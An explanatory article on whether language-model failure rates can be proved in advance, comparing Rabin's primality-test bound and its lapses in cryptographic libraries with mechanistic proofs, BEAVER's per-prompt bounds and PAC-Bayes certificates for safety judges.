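# Can the failure rate of a language model be bounded in advance, or only measured?

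## What a failure bound is, and how a primality test gets one

A large language model is a program that takes in text, computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next, and builds its answer by drawing one piece at a time according to those probabilities. Its developers create it by running a procedure, not by writing rules for its answers. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a large body of existing text well.

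Such a program sometimes answers wrongly. Its failure rate is the probability that its output is wrong, by a stated standard, on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The rate can change with the distribution even when the model stays the same. A model that gets every addition right and every long division wrong has a failure rate of 2% if 98% of the questions are additions and the rest are long divisions. At a school where half the questions are long divisions, its failure rate is 50%. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a reliability figure is based on and the inputs the system later receives.

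Let e(x) be the probability that the system errs on input x, and D(x) the probability that x comes up. The failure rate is the average Σ D(x)·e(x) over all inputs. A worst-case guarantee limits e(x) for every x. Because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, that limit also applies to the failure rate, for any D. The reverse does not hold, since the imaginary model has a failure rate of 2% and still fails on every long division.

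An a priori bound is an upper limit on a failure rate that someone proves before seeing any test result. Counting failures on a sample gives a test-based bound instead. Some randomized algorithms have a priori bounds, and one of the clearest examples is a test that cryptographers use to find prime numbers.

### The Miller–Rabin test step by step

Encryption systems such as RSA need primes too large to check by trying every possible divisor. In their lecture notes *Primality Testing*, Valiant and Wootters (2026) trace a fast method to 1976, when Gary Miller and Michael Rabin described nearly the same algorithm. Miller's version makes no random choices, but its speed depends on an unproved conjecture, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. Rabin's version avoids the need for that conjecture by drawing random numbers.

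The test uses remainders, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Two facts hold when n is an odd prime. First, Fermat's little theorem states that bⁿ⁻¹ mod n is 1 for every b from 1 to n − 1. Second, the only numbers in that range whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1, which behaves like −1. This is because a² − 1 equals (a − 1)(a + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Either fact can be false when n is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, and the test looks for a case where one is.

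1. Write n − 1 as 2^q × m, with m odd.
2. Draw a number b, the base, at random from 1 to n − 1.
3. Compute bᵐ mod n. If the result is 1 or n − 1, then n passes the round.
4. Otherwise square the result, mod n, up to q − 1 times. If n − 1 turns up, n passes.
5. If n − 1 never turns up, declare n composite.

Step 5 is always correct. If n is prime, repeated squaring must reach bⁿ⁻¹ = 1, and the value before the first 1, if there is one, must be n − 1, because the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and n − 1. So if the sequence neither starts at 1 nor contains n − 1, n is not prime. The test's only possible error is to pass a composite.

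For example, n = 221 is 13 × 17. Since n − 1 = 220 = 4 × 55, the test computes the 55th power and squares it at most once. The last column of the table goes one squaring further than the test needs, to show where each sequence ends.

| Base b | b⁵⁵ mod 221 | squared | squared again | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 47 | 220 | 1 | 221 passes |
| 137 | 188 | 205 | 35 | 221 is composite |

With base 174, one squaring gives 220, which is −1 mod 221, so 221 passes the test as a prime would. Base 137 shows that it is composite. Higgins used the same number as an example in *The Rabin-Miller Probabilistic Primality Test* and found that only 6 of the 220 bases mislead: 1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220. Two of these are 1 and −1, which mislead for any odd composite. The other four are square roots of −1 mod 221, and a prime modulus would allow at most two such roots.

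Nobody has to find such bases by trial if the factors of n are known. Schoof (2010), in *Rabin-Miller*, proves an exact formula for the number of misleading bases:

(1 + (2^(μd) − 1) / (2^d − 1)) × the product of gcd(m, p − 1) over the primes p that divide n

In this formula, d is the number of different primes p that divide n, 2^μ is the largest power of 2 that divides p − 1 for every such p, and gcd is the greatest common divisor. For 221, d = 2 and μ = 2, so the bracket equals 1 + 15/3 = 6, and both gcds are 1. The formula is no use for testing because it requires the prime factors of n, and anyone who has those already knows whether n is prime.

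### At most a quarter of the bases mislead

Someone testing a number for primality doesn't know its factors, so a bound on the test's failure rate can't depend on knowing them. Rabin (1980) proved such a bound in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*. For every composite n above 4, at least three quarters of the bases from 1 to n − 1 show that n is composite, so at most a quarter make the test mistake it for a prime.

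Valiant and Wootters prove only the weaker limit of one half, but their proof is short and shows where such a theorem comes from. The bases that share no factor with n form a group under multiplication mod n, meaning that products stay inside the set and every member has an inverse there. (A base that does share a factor always exposes n.) The proof uses r, the exponent at the last stage of squaring where at least one base gives −1. For 221, r is 110, because 21¹¹⁰ gives −1. Every misleading base must give 1 or −1 when raised to the power r, since it either started at 1 or reached −1 by then.

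The bases with this property form a subgroup, and by Lagrange's theorem the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group. A subgroup that leaves out one member therefore leaves out at least half, so it is enough to find one base outside it. For 221, one such base is 86, which leaves the same remainder as 21 on division by 13 and remainder 1 on division by 17. Its 110th power is −1 mod 13 but 1 mod 17, so it is neither 1 nor −1 mod 221 (it is 103). The same construction works for any odd composite with two different prime factors, and a separate argument covers powers of a single prime. Rabin's proof uses a similar but finer count to lower the bound from a half to a quarter.

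For n = 9, two of the eight bases, 1 and 8, mislead. That is exactly a quarter, so the theorem's bound cannot be lowered. Some larger numbers come close to it, such as Rabin's example 652,969,351 = 271 × 811 × 2971, for which 24.87% of the bases mislead. The bound is tight for these numbers, meaning close to the true value, but loose for 221, where 6 of the 220 bases mislead, or under 3%. Rabin reported that in actual runs the first or second base always exposed a composite.

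One round has an error limit of 25%, and additional rounds lower it. If the tester draws k bases independently, the probability that all of them mislead is at most (1/4)ᵏ, or 4⁻ᵏ. Thirty rounds bring it below one in 10¹⁸, which Rabin thought small compared with the error rate of computers at the time. In the notation used above, e(n) is zero for every prime and at most 4⁻ᵏ for every composite. The failure rate is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ for any distribution of numbers, and this can be proved without running the test.

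### What carries the bound, and what it is a bound on

Three things carry this result: a theorem about every input, randomness that the tester draws, and independent repeats.

Fermat's test, which has no such theorem, shows why the theorem matters. It checks only whether bⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For most composites, at least half the bases fail this check, but for the Carmichael numbers, every base that shares no factor with n passes. Rabin's 652,969,351 is a Carmichael number. About 99.5% of its bases pass, so repeating the test fifty times would show that it is composite less than a quarter of the time. Fermat's test works well on average because Carmichael numbers are rare, but it has no useful worst-case guarantee.

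The probability comes only from the tester's random choice of b. Rabin assumes nothing about how the numbers under test arise, and stresses that his theorem needs no averaging over them. The bound therefore holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses n, because the opponent cannot choose b.

Repeating the test lowers the error only because each round picks its base independently at random. Fifty rounds with the same base give the same answer fifty times, so the error bound stays at 25% instead of falling to 4⁻⁵⁰.

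Even then, 4⁻ᵏ limits the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that has passed is composite. Rabin himself warned against this confusion, because a given n either is prime or is not. His bound means that 2¹⁰⁰ applications of the fifty-round test will produce at most one wrong answer on average.

One can give the other probability a sense by drawing n at random, but then its value depends on how common primes are. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, works this out for a related test, Solovay–Strassen, and remarks that textbooks often get it wrong. The same reasoning carries over to Miller–Rabin. Among odd numbers of about 77 digits, roughly 2 in 177 are prime. Take 177 such numbers and test each with k bases. Both primes pass. Of the 175 composites, at most 175/4ᵏ pass on average. The share of composites among the numbers that passed is therefore at most

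175 / (175 + 2 × 4ᵏ)

After one round, this limit is about 96%, while the limit on the chance that a given composite passes is 25%. After ten rounds, the two limits are about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in a million. If an opponent supplies only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the tester runs.

The 96% limit is correct but very loose, because it is calculated as if every composite were as likely as 9 to pass the test, and most are less likely to. Caldwell, in *Probable-primes*, lists bounds by Su Hee Kim and Carl Pomerance on the chance that a randomly drawn odd number is composite after it has passed one round of the weaker Fermat test. The limit is about 7% for numbers of up to 60 digits, under 1 in 10,000 for up to 80 digits, and about 3 in 100 million for up to 100. These bounds are also a priori, since Kim and Pomerance proved them, but they are averages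 and apply only to numbers that really are drawn at random.

### How the bound lapses

Cryptographic software does not always draw its own numbers. In some protocols a server sends its clients a number that is supposed to be prime, and a well-chosen composite in its place can let an eavesdropper recover the secret key. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, examined how more than a dozen software libraries would fare against a sender who builds composites to fool them. Several of the libraries used Miller–Rabin and cited its error bound without meeting its conditions. A selection, with t for the number of rounds:

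| Library, as of 2018 | Where the bases came from | Stated error limit | Highest failure rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU GMP | a generator that restarts in the same state | 4⁻ᵗ | 100%, for up to 15 rounds |
| LibTomMath | the first t entries of a fixed list of primes | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% |
| JSBN | random picks from the primes below 1000 | 2⁻ᵗ | 100% |
| OpenSSL | random, with 2 rounds for large numbers | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1/16 |
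| Bouncy Castle (C#) | random, with rounds set by the user | met by 4⁻ᵗ | 4⁻ᵗ |

GMP's random number generator started from the same state on every call, so the bases depended only on n, and anyone could work them out in advance. Albrecht and colleagues generated composites of a kind that pass for nearly a quarter of bases and ran GMP's test on them until one passed 15 rounds, the lowest number the documentation recommended. The search took about four years of processor time, spread over 872 cores. The number they found passes those 15 rounds every time, although the documentation put the chance of a composite passing at about one in a billion.

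JSBN picked its bases at random, but only from a short list of primes. Rabin's theorem limits the fraction of bases from 1 to n − 1 that a composite n can pass, but doesn't limit that fraction within a particular subset. There is a known method for constructing composites that pass the test for every prime base below 1000, so they pass no matter which of those primes the library picks or how many times it picks.

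OpenSSL's case is perhaps more instructive for language models, because it shows distribution shift in a setting where every probability is known. OpenSSL drew fresh random bases each time, but its default number of rounds came from an average-case estimate that two rounds bring the error below 2⁻⁸⁰ for a large number drawn at random. That estimate is sound for a program that generates its own primes. Albrecht and colleagues instead supplied composites of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), with x odd and both factors prime. About a quarter of the bases mislead the test on each of these (for 1891 = 31 × 61, 450 of 1890 do), so two rounds let such a number through with probability about 1/16. Rabin's worst-case bound for two rounds is also 1/16, so his theorem held. The much smaller average-case figure failed because the inputs no longer came from the distribution it assumed.

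Some developers changed their code after hearing of these results. WolfSSL, which had used the same fixed list of bases as LibTomMath, switched to pseudorandom ones. GMP's code had not changed when the paper appeared.

### Two answers for language models

One view is that a language model's failure rate can be limited in advance, by proof or by design, much as Rabin's bound limits a primality test's. A trained model is a finite mathematical object whose weights fix the probability of every possible output for any input. Once the standard of error is exact, e(x) is therefore as definite for a model as the share of misleading bases is for 221. The answers vary because the operator draws them at random, just as the tester draws a base. No theorem covers all inputs to a language model, but fast primality testing had no such theorem either until the 1970s.

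Even without a theorem about a model's weights, an engineer can put the model inside a larger system and prove something about another part of that system. Rabin's procedure for finding large primes works this way. It starts from an arbitrary number and tests one candidate after another. No candidate is guaranteed to be prime, but the test limits the chance of accepting a composite. If every answer from a model had to pass a check with a proven error limit, the chance that a given wrong answer passed would have the same limit, however unreliable the model.

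The opposing answer is that any figure for a model's reliability rests on how the model has performed so far. Rabin could prove a bound for all composites because "composite" has an exact definition and composites share an algebraic structure that limits the misleading bases to a small part of the whole. There is no such definition of a wrong diagnosis or a misleading summary. Doctors, readers and later events settle those cases, rather than a calculation on the weights. Training also leaves no known structure that could serve the purpose the subgroup serves in Rabin's proof. Without a bound for each input, only an average over inputs remains. That average depends on what users ask, which someone has to observe and which may change, as the inputs did for OpenSSL. Asking the model the same question many times does not obviously help, since each answer comes from the same weights and an error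 fixed in them can recur.

Those who hold this view can add that number theorists also rely on track records. Albrecht and colleagues advised developers to adopt the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round to base 2 with a different type of test. It has no proved error bound. The argument for using it is that nobody has found a composite that passes, and a check of all numbers below 2⁶⁴ found none. Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many composites pass it.

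## Bounds proved from the model's own weights and probabilities

A model's weights determine the probability of every output, and researchers have used this fact to develop two kinds of proof. The first uses the weights to bound how often a model errs over a whole set of inputs, but so far it has worked only for very small networks. The second uses the probabilities a model computes for a single prompt to bound how often the answer breaks a stated rule, and it works for models with tens of billions of weights.

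### Proving accuracy from the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each network was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

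That figure is already proved, because Gross and colleagues ran the networks on every possible input, which gives the exact failure rate of 0.08%. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and four numbers was the longest input the researchers could feasibly check in full. Language models commonly have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than 10⁵¹ possible prompts of ten tokens.

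A shorter proof has to cover many inputs with one calculation, which requires knowing how the network works. Gross and colleagues analyzed their networks and found that they use a simple method. A transformer's attention step gives each position in the input a share of attention and combines information from the positions in those proportions. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The largest number therefore usually gets nearly all the attention, and the network copies whatever it attends to.

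The proof's main shortcut relies on attention forming a weighted average. For the input 23, 61, 7, 40, the proof substitutes simpler sequences that keep the largest number, 61, and the last number, 40, and contain at most one other value, either 23 or 7. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of largest, last and third number, and a program checks them while assuming the least favourable order. The proof counts an input as an error if any of its simpler versions fails this check, even if the network gets that input right.

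Other proofs save more computation by taking the worst case of each part of the network separately. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy, at least | Failure rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 4.69% |
| Separate worst cases, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |
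| Separate worst cases, no correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 65.1% |

Checking simplified sequences cuts the work by a factor of about four million and still gives a useful bound. Cutting it by another factor of 16 lowers the proved accuracy by 25 percentage points.

A small example shows what the correction in the third row does. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same quantity y. When y is 1 the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 2 they are 0 and 10, so the total is always 10. Minimizing each part separately gives a lower bound of only 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses y = 2 for the first part and y = 1 for the second. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of y from one part to the other before finding the minima, which recovers the full 10 in this example. In their networks, the correction doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

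Each of these proofs combines a mathematical argument that holds for any weights with a calculation on the weights of one network. A mistaken account of how the network works can therefore make the bound loose but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations of neural networks, since a better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

The bounds in the table assume that all inputs are equally likely, but the method also works for other distributions. The simplified-sequence proof shows that the network is right on particular inputs, so adding up the probabilities of those inputs gives a bound under any distribution. If the distribution changed, as it did when OpenSSL's average-case estimate failed, one would only have to recalculate the sum.

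### Why the proofs loosen in larger networks

Small errors weakened the proofs even though the networks in this study have only a single layer. Gross and colleagues replaced several of a network's tables of weights with simpler approximations. Each approximation was close, and the combined error was small. But a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show that they don't. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, which made the accuracy bound vacuous. In another of their proofs, a crude limit on leftover errors reduced the proved accuracy to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

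More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a proof could follow the error through a deep network:

error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n − 1) + new error in layer n

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 10.23 after ten and more than ten million after thirty. The true error may stay small, since few differences are stretched by the full factor of K at every layer.

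The same work also addresses the problem that Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. It derives a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity in all layers as a combination of shared features. In principle this works for any model that has a crosscoder. The experiments included a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative for individual layers of one type, but vacuous for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same artificial neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of the activity at a neuron from 30% to 80%, so this error can be reduced, though not yet by enough. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also reports that Wu and colleagues (2025), studying small networks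 that carry out group operations, got a tighter bound from a proof of the same length by explaining the mechanism in more detail.

Many networks include normalization steps, which stop the error limit from growing with depth. Each step rescales a list of d numbers so that they add up to zero and their squares add up to d. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that none of these numbers can then be larger than √(d − 1), however much error the earlier layers have contributed. This limit can be far wider than the values that actually occur. It is about 1.7 for four numbers and about 64 for 4,096, although the typical size of the numbers is 1 in both cases.

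That work, like most verification of neural networks, concerns small neighbourhoods around a single input. The usual question is whether a slight change to the input, such as a few altered pixels, can change the output. A proof that it can't is a worst-case guarantee for that neighbourhood, but it doesn't show that the original output was right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), whose method depends on a leading verifier, acknowledges that such programs remain limited for state-of-the-art models, though they are improving quickly.

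### Bounding the outputs for one prompt

Fixing a single prompt and running the model exactly as it is avoids both the huge number of inputs and the looseness of bounds computed layer by layer. The bound then applies to e(x), the probability of a failure on input x. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes such a bound. The program requires a constraint, a rule that another program can check on any finished answer.

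The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. One run of the model on the text so far, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole text. BEAVER explores the tree as follows:

1. Set the lower limit on the probability of satisfying the constraint to 0 and the upper limit to 1.
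2. Pick the most probable unfinished text and run the model once to get the probabilities of its continuations.
3. When a finished answer satisfies the constraint, add its probability to the lower limit.
4. When an answer violates the constraint, subtract its probability from the upper limit. If no continuation could repair the violation, do this without waiting for the answer to end.
5. Repeat until every unexplored text is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

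Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the constraint requires the answer to name 56 and no other number, in digits or words. An imaginary model has three possible first tokens, "56", "fifty" and "54".

| Pass | Text explored | Continuations and their total probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "56" 0.70; "fifty" 0.20; "54" 0.10, violates | 0 | 0.90 |
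| 2 | "56" | end of answer 0.63, satisfies; "56 or" 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 3 | "fifty" | "fifty-six" 0.16; "fifty-four" 0.04, violates | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 4 | "fifty-six" | end of answer 0.16, satisfies | 0.79 | 0.86 |

After four passes, the model's failure probability on this prompt lies between 14% and 21%. The gap of 7 percentage points is the probability of the one unexplored text, "56 or", which may or may not continue acceptably. The interval has no confidence level because BEAVER reads the probabilities from the model rather than estimating them from sampled answers.

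Suresh and colleagues tested four models with between 4 and 70 billion weights on 100 mathematical word problems. The problems have letters in place of numbers, and a correct answer is a formula that equals the reference formula for all values of the letters. BEAVER used at most 100 forward passes per problem to bound the average probability of a correct answer. The comparison method draws whole answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it finds.

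| Model | Drawing whole answers | BEAVER | Width of BEAVER's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1–43.3% | 34.3–35.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6–70.4% | 39.5–43.9% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4–54.1% | 40.4–42.6% | 2.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0–55.2% | 43.5–45.4% | 1.9 points |

For Qwen3-4B, this gives a proved failure rate of between 64.4% and 65.7% if all 100 problems are equally likely. The bound doesn't cover any other problems. It also holds only for the settings used in the test, because other ways of drawing tokens from the model's probabilities would change the tree.

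A revised version of the paper adds a fifth model, Gemma-3-12B, and tests three tasks, each with 300 prompts worded to provoke violations. In one task, the model must not reveal any of 3,294 email addresses made public with the internal mail of the energy company Enron. Answers in this task were at most 16 tokens long, and 15 to 26 passes per prompt brought the average gap to 4.3 points or less. The other two tasks, avoiding insecure code and avoiding toxic text, allowed answers of up to 32 tokens and were much harder. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results as the tolerance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

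| Task | Tolerance | Passes per prompt | Average gap | Failure proved above 10% | Failure proved below 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 0.01 | 219 | 39.3 points | 100 | 24 | 176 |
| Secure code | 0.001 | 1,161 | 24.7 points | 104 | 53 | 143 |
| Secure code | 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15.3 points | 108 | 93 | 99 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 82 | 26.8 points | 48 | 134 | 118 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 561 | 22.4 points | 53 | 144 | 103 |
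| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 4,068 | 17.8 points | 54 | 151 | 95 |

Proving that a model fails often is easier than proving that it fails rarely. A few high-probability failures are enough to show a high failure rate, while showing a low one requires accounting for nearly all the probability across possible answers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer, which can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. Their search follows a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with harmful answers. If that direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the limit still holds. To get an upper limit, they need to sample answers at random, and that limit holds only at a stated confidence level.

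### Obstacles of cost and an obstacle of principle

Enough computing power would remove some of these difficulties. A model that reads and writes texts of limited length has finitely many inputs and outputs, so an exact calculation is possible in principle, though nobody could carry it out.

Suresh and colleagues prove that any program that explores one unfinished text per pass must explore every text whose probability exceeds the tolerance. BEAVER explores only those texts, so no other search order would need fewer passes. The number of passes becomes very large for long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens and less than one in a billion at 200. The failure limit can't be lower than the probability left unexplored, so proving a failure probability of at most one in a million would require resolving all but a millionth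 of the probability in the tree. For secure code, the best average left 15% unresolved.

A proof from the weights might avoid this search, because one argument can cover many texts at once. It is not yet known whether such proofs can be both short and tight for large models. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, a tight bound would need a very long proof, and better mathematics would not shorten it much.

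Both kinds of proof also need a rule that decides whether each possible output counts as a failure, and more computing power doesn't provide one. No such rule exists for whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Researchers can instead prove bounds for a substitute. For toxic text, Suresh and colleagues used the score of Detoxify, a neural network that rates how toxic a text is, and counted 0.5 or more as a violation. The bounds apply to that score, so any mistakes Detoxify makes carry over to them. The exact cut-off made little difference in an earlier run on 318 prompts, where moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 changed the number of prompts with a proved risk for Gemma-3-12B from 251 to 242. This stability doesn't show that the scores match what readers find toxic.

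An output can satisfy the constraint on code just by being incomplete. Suresh and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For one model, the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check in 164 cases, but in 80 of these the final answer had a proved risk of being insecure. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the line where the insecure code would go.

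Supporters of formal methods can reply that many useful properties are narrow enough to define exactly. There is a complete definition of a right answer for the word problems, for finding the largest of four numbers, and for mathematical proofs written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. For safety, an operator may need only a partial rule. A company might not care how a model words its replies as long as it never issues a command that deletes files.

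This reply is sound for harms that someone has thought of and can describe to a program. The rule about Enron addresses is exact, and a proof that a model almost never breaks it would help the people on the list. But under the rule, any address not on the list counts as harmless, including the private address of someone who never worked with Enron.

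## What learning theory says about error rates in advance

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a program can learn from examples. Its bounds need neither an account of how a model works inside nor a search through its possible answers. They start from how often the model errs on the examples that trained it, and they limit its error rate on new examples from the same distribution:

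error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + penalty

A generalization bound is a guarantee that, with high probability, a model's error rate on new examples from the same distribution as its training data will be at most its training error rate plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the complexity of the model, because a flexible enough model can memorize its training examples and still fail on every new one. The penalty shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

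### Turning training error into a bound

Suppose someone chooses a model and then draws n independent examples to test it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured error rate is below the true rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With 792 examples, the true rate is therefore at most 4.3 percentage points above the measured rate, at 95% confidence.

Training selects a model for its good results on a sample that has already been drawn, so luck matters more than when the model is fixed first. Among a million models that answer yes-or-no questions by coin flip, a few will get at least 58% of 792 questions right.

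A compression bound allows for this luck by covering every model that training could have produced. Before seeing the data, one divides the permitted risk of a false bound among all these models. A model gets a share of 2^(−C) if a fixed program can rebuild it from a file of C bits, so simple models get larger shares. (The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no file is the beginning of another.) Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share gives a bound that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, take as their starting point:

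R ≤ R̂ + √( (C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here R is the model's error rate on new examples, R̂ is its error rate on the n training examples, C is the length of its file in bits, and δ is the allowed probability that an unlucky sample makes the bound false (0.05 for 95% confidence). If C exceeds about 2.9 bits per training example, the penalty alone reaches 100%, so the bound is vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to training that produces a probability distribution over models instead of a single model.

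Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, report files of very different lengths. They adapted existing language models to a new task by training a small set of additional numbers, an adaptor, and leaving the original weights alone. The original weights existed before the training examples came in, so they can be part of the decoding program, and the file has to hold only the adaptor. One of the smallest adaptors takes 80 bits for a model with 8 billion weights, plus 11 bits to record the file's length. A more usual adaptor, for a model with 1 billion weights, takes 810,384 bits plus 28. At 95% confidence, the formula gives these penalties:

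| Length of file | 792 examples | 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 91 bits | 20.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 810,412 bits | 1,883 points | 96.7 points |

If each adapted model errs on 15% of its training examples, then with the small adaptor, the error rate on new examples is at most 35.4% for the smaller sample and 16.0% for the larger one. With the large adaptor, the bound is vacuous for both samples, since it is 112% even with 300,567 examples.

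Computing R̂ requires the model's results, although the formula can be proved before training. In effect, the training examples serve as a test, and the penalty corrects for the model having been fitted to them. A generalization bound is therefore closer to a test-based bound than to Rabin's a priori bound for primality testing. It holds only at a stated confidence and only for the distribution that supplied the examples, while Rabin's theorem needs no assumption about the inputs.

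### Bounds on predicting the next token

Early generalization bounds measured complexity by the range of functions a network could represent. They were vacuous for neural networks, which can fit even randomly labelled data. File length is a better measure, but an ordinary language model's file is far too long. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, which take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. A non-vacuous bound allows about 2.9 bits per example, so this model would need almost 700 million independent examples. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, because each depends on those before it, so Lotfi and colleagues counted whole documents as examples.

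Lotfi and colleagues then made the file shorter. Their version of GPT-2 starts from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a seed, so the file doesn't need to store them. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the full set of weights. With this method, they obtained what they describe as the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for the initial training of large language models. The table lists their upper limits for new documents.

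| Quantity bounded | Compressed GPT-2 | Ordinary GPT-2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token is not the model's first choice | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| It is not among the first 10 choices | 77.90% | 100% | 99.98% |
| It is not among the first 100 choices | 58.34% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Average loss per token, in bits | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |

The loss in the last row is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A loss of 12.12 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,450. The bound requires a loss with a maximum, which this one lacks, so Lotfi and colleagues capped it by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions.

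The compressed GPT-2, which has a proven bound, performs much worse than the ordinary model, which has none. On documents outside the training set, the compressed model's loss was 10.53 bits, equivalent to giving the actual token a probability of about 1 in 1,500. The ordinary model's loss was 4.35 bits, or about 1 in 20. The compressed model also often wrote ungrammatical text. Model size made little difference to the bounds. For five models with 124 to 849 million weights, the upper bound on the rate of first-choice errors stayed between 95.99% and 96.69%.

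Lotfi and colleagues wanted to know whether language models do more than memorize, and a limit of 96.41% helps answer that. A model that had only memorized its training text would have no such guarantee on new documents. When they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the limit on first-choice errors became vacuous, which suggests that the original limit depended on patterns in word order. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), by several of the same researchers, extends the approach to larger models by using individual tokens as data points, which far outnumber documents in a text collection.

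Neither set of bounds limits how often a model gives a false answer, because both concern errors in predicting the next token. If a document continues "She was very" with "tired" and the model's first choice is "sleepy", that counts as an error, although the model has said nothing false. If the document contains a common myth and the model predicts it word for word, that counts as a success. The next-token error rate can't be converted into the failure rate of the model's answers, so even a tight bound on the first would not bound the second.

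### A certificate for language-model judges

Lamb and colleagues bound something closer to a failure rate. Their models are safety judges, which classify a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Companies use such judges to block or flag the output of other models. Every example in the data has a label that counts as the right answer, and a judge errs when its classification differs from that label.

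The certificates cover five judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families. Lamb and colleagues adapted each judge to four public collections of labelled examples:

- Egida contains attempts to trick models into harmful answers, with responses from ten different models. The label is the majority verdict of five people.
- OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts, which count as unsafe if they fall under any of eight headings, such as violence or self-harm.
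- Aegis 2.0 asks for a verdict on a prompt and a response together, and either one can make the pair unsafe.
- BeaverTails asks for a verdict on the response alone.

Their smallest type of adaptor has one to four trained numbers for each layer of the judge, each rounded to as few as 2 bits. Earlier designs also stored a separate 16-bit scaling factor for each layer, which took up most of the file. Sharing one factor across all the layers cut the file from 576 bits to 80 for the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard. The certificates use a PAC-Bayes formula that gives limits about 1.5 percentage points lower, on average, than the simple formula above. Each range in the table runs from the best of the five judges to the worst.

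| Collection | Training examples | Certified error rate, at most | Measured error, same judges | Measured error with ordinary adaptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

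On BeaverTails, the certificates are within about two percentage points of the measured error rates. On Egida, they are roughly twice the measured rates or more. The ordinary adaptors have files of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and their certificates are vacuous on all four collections.

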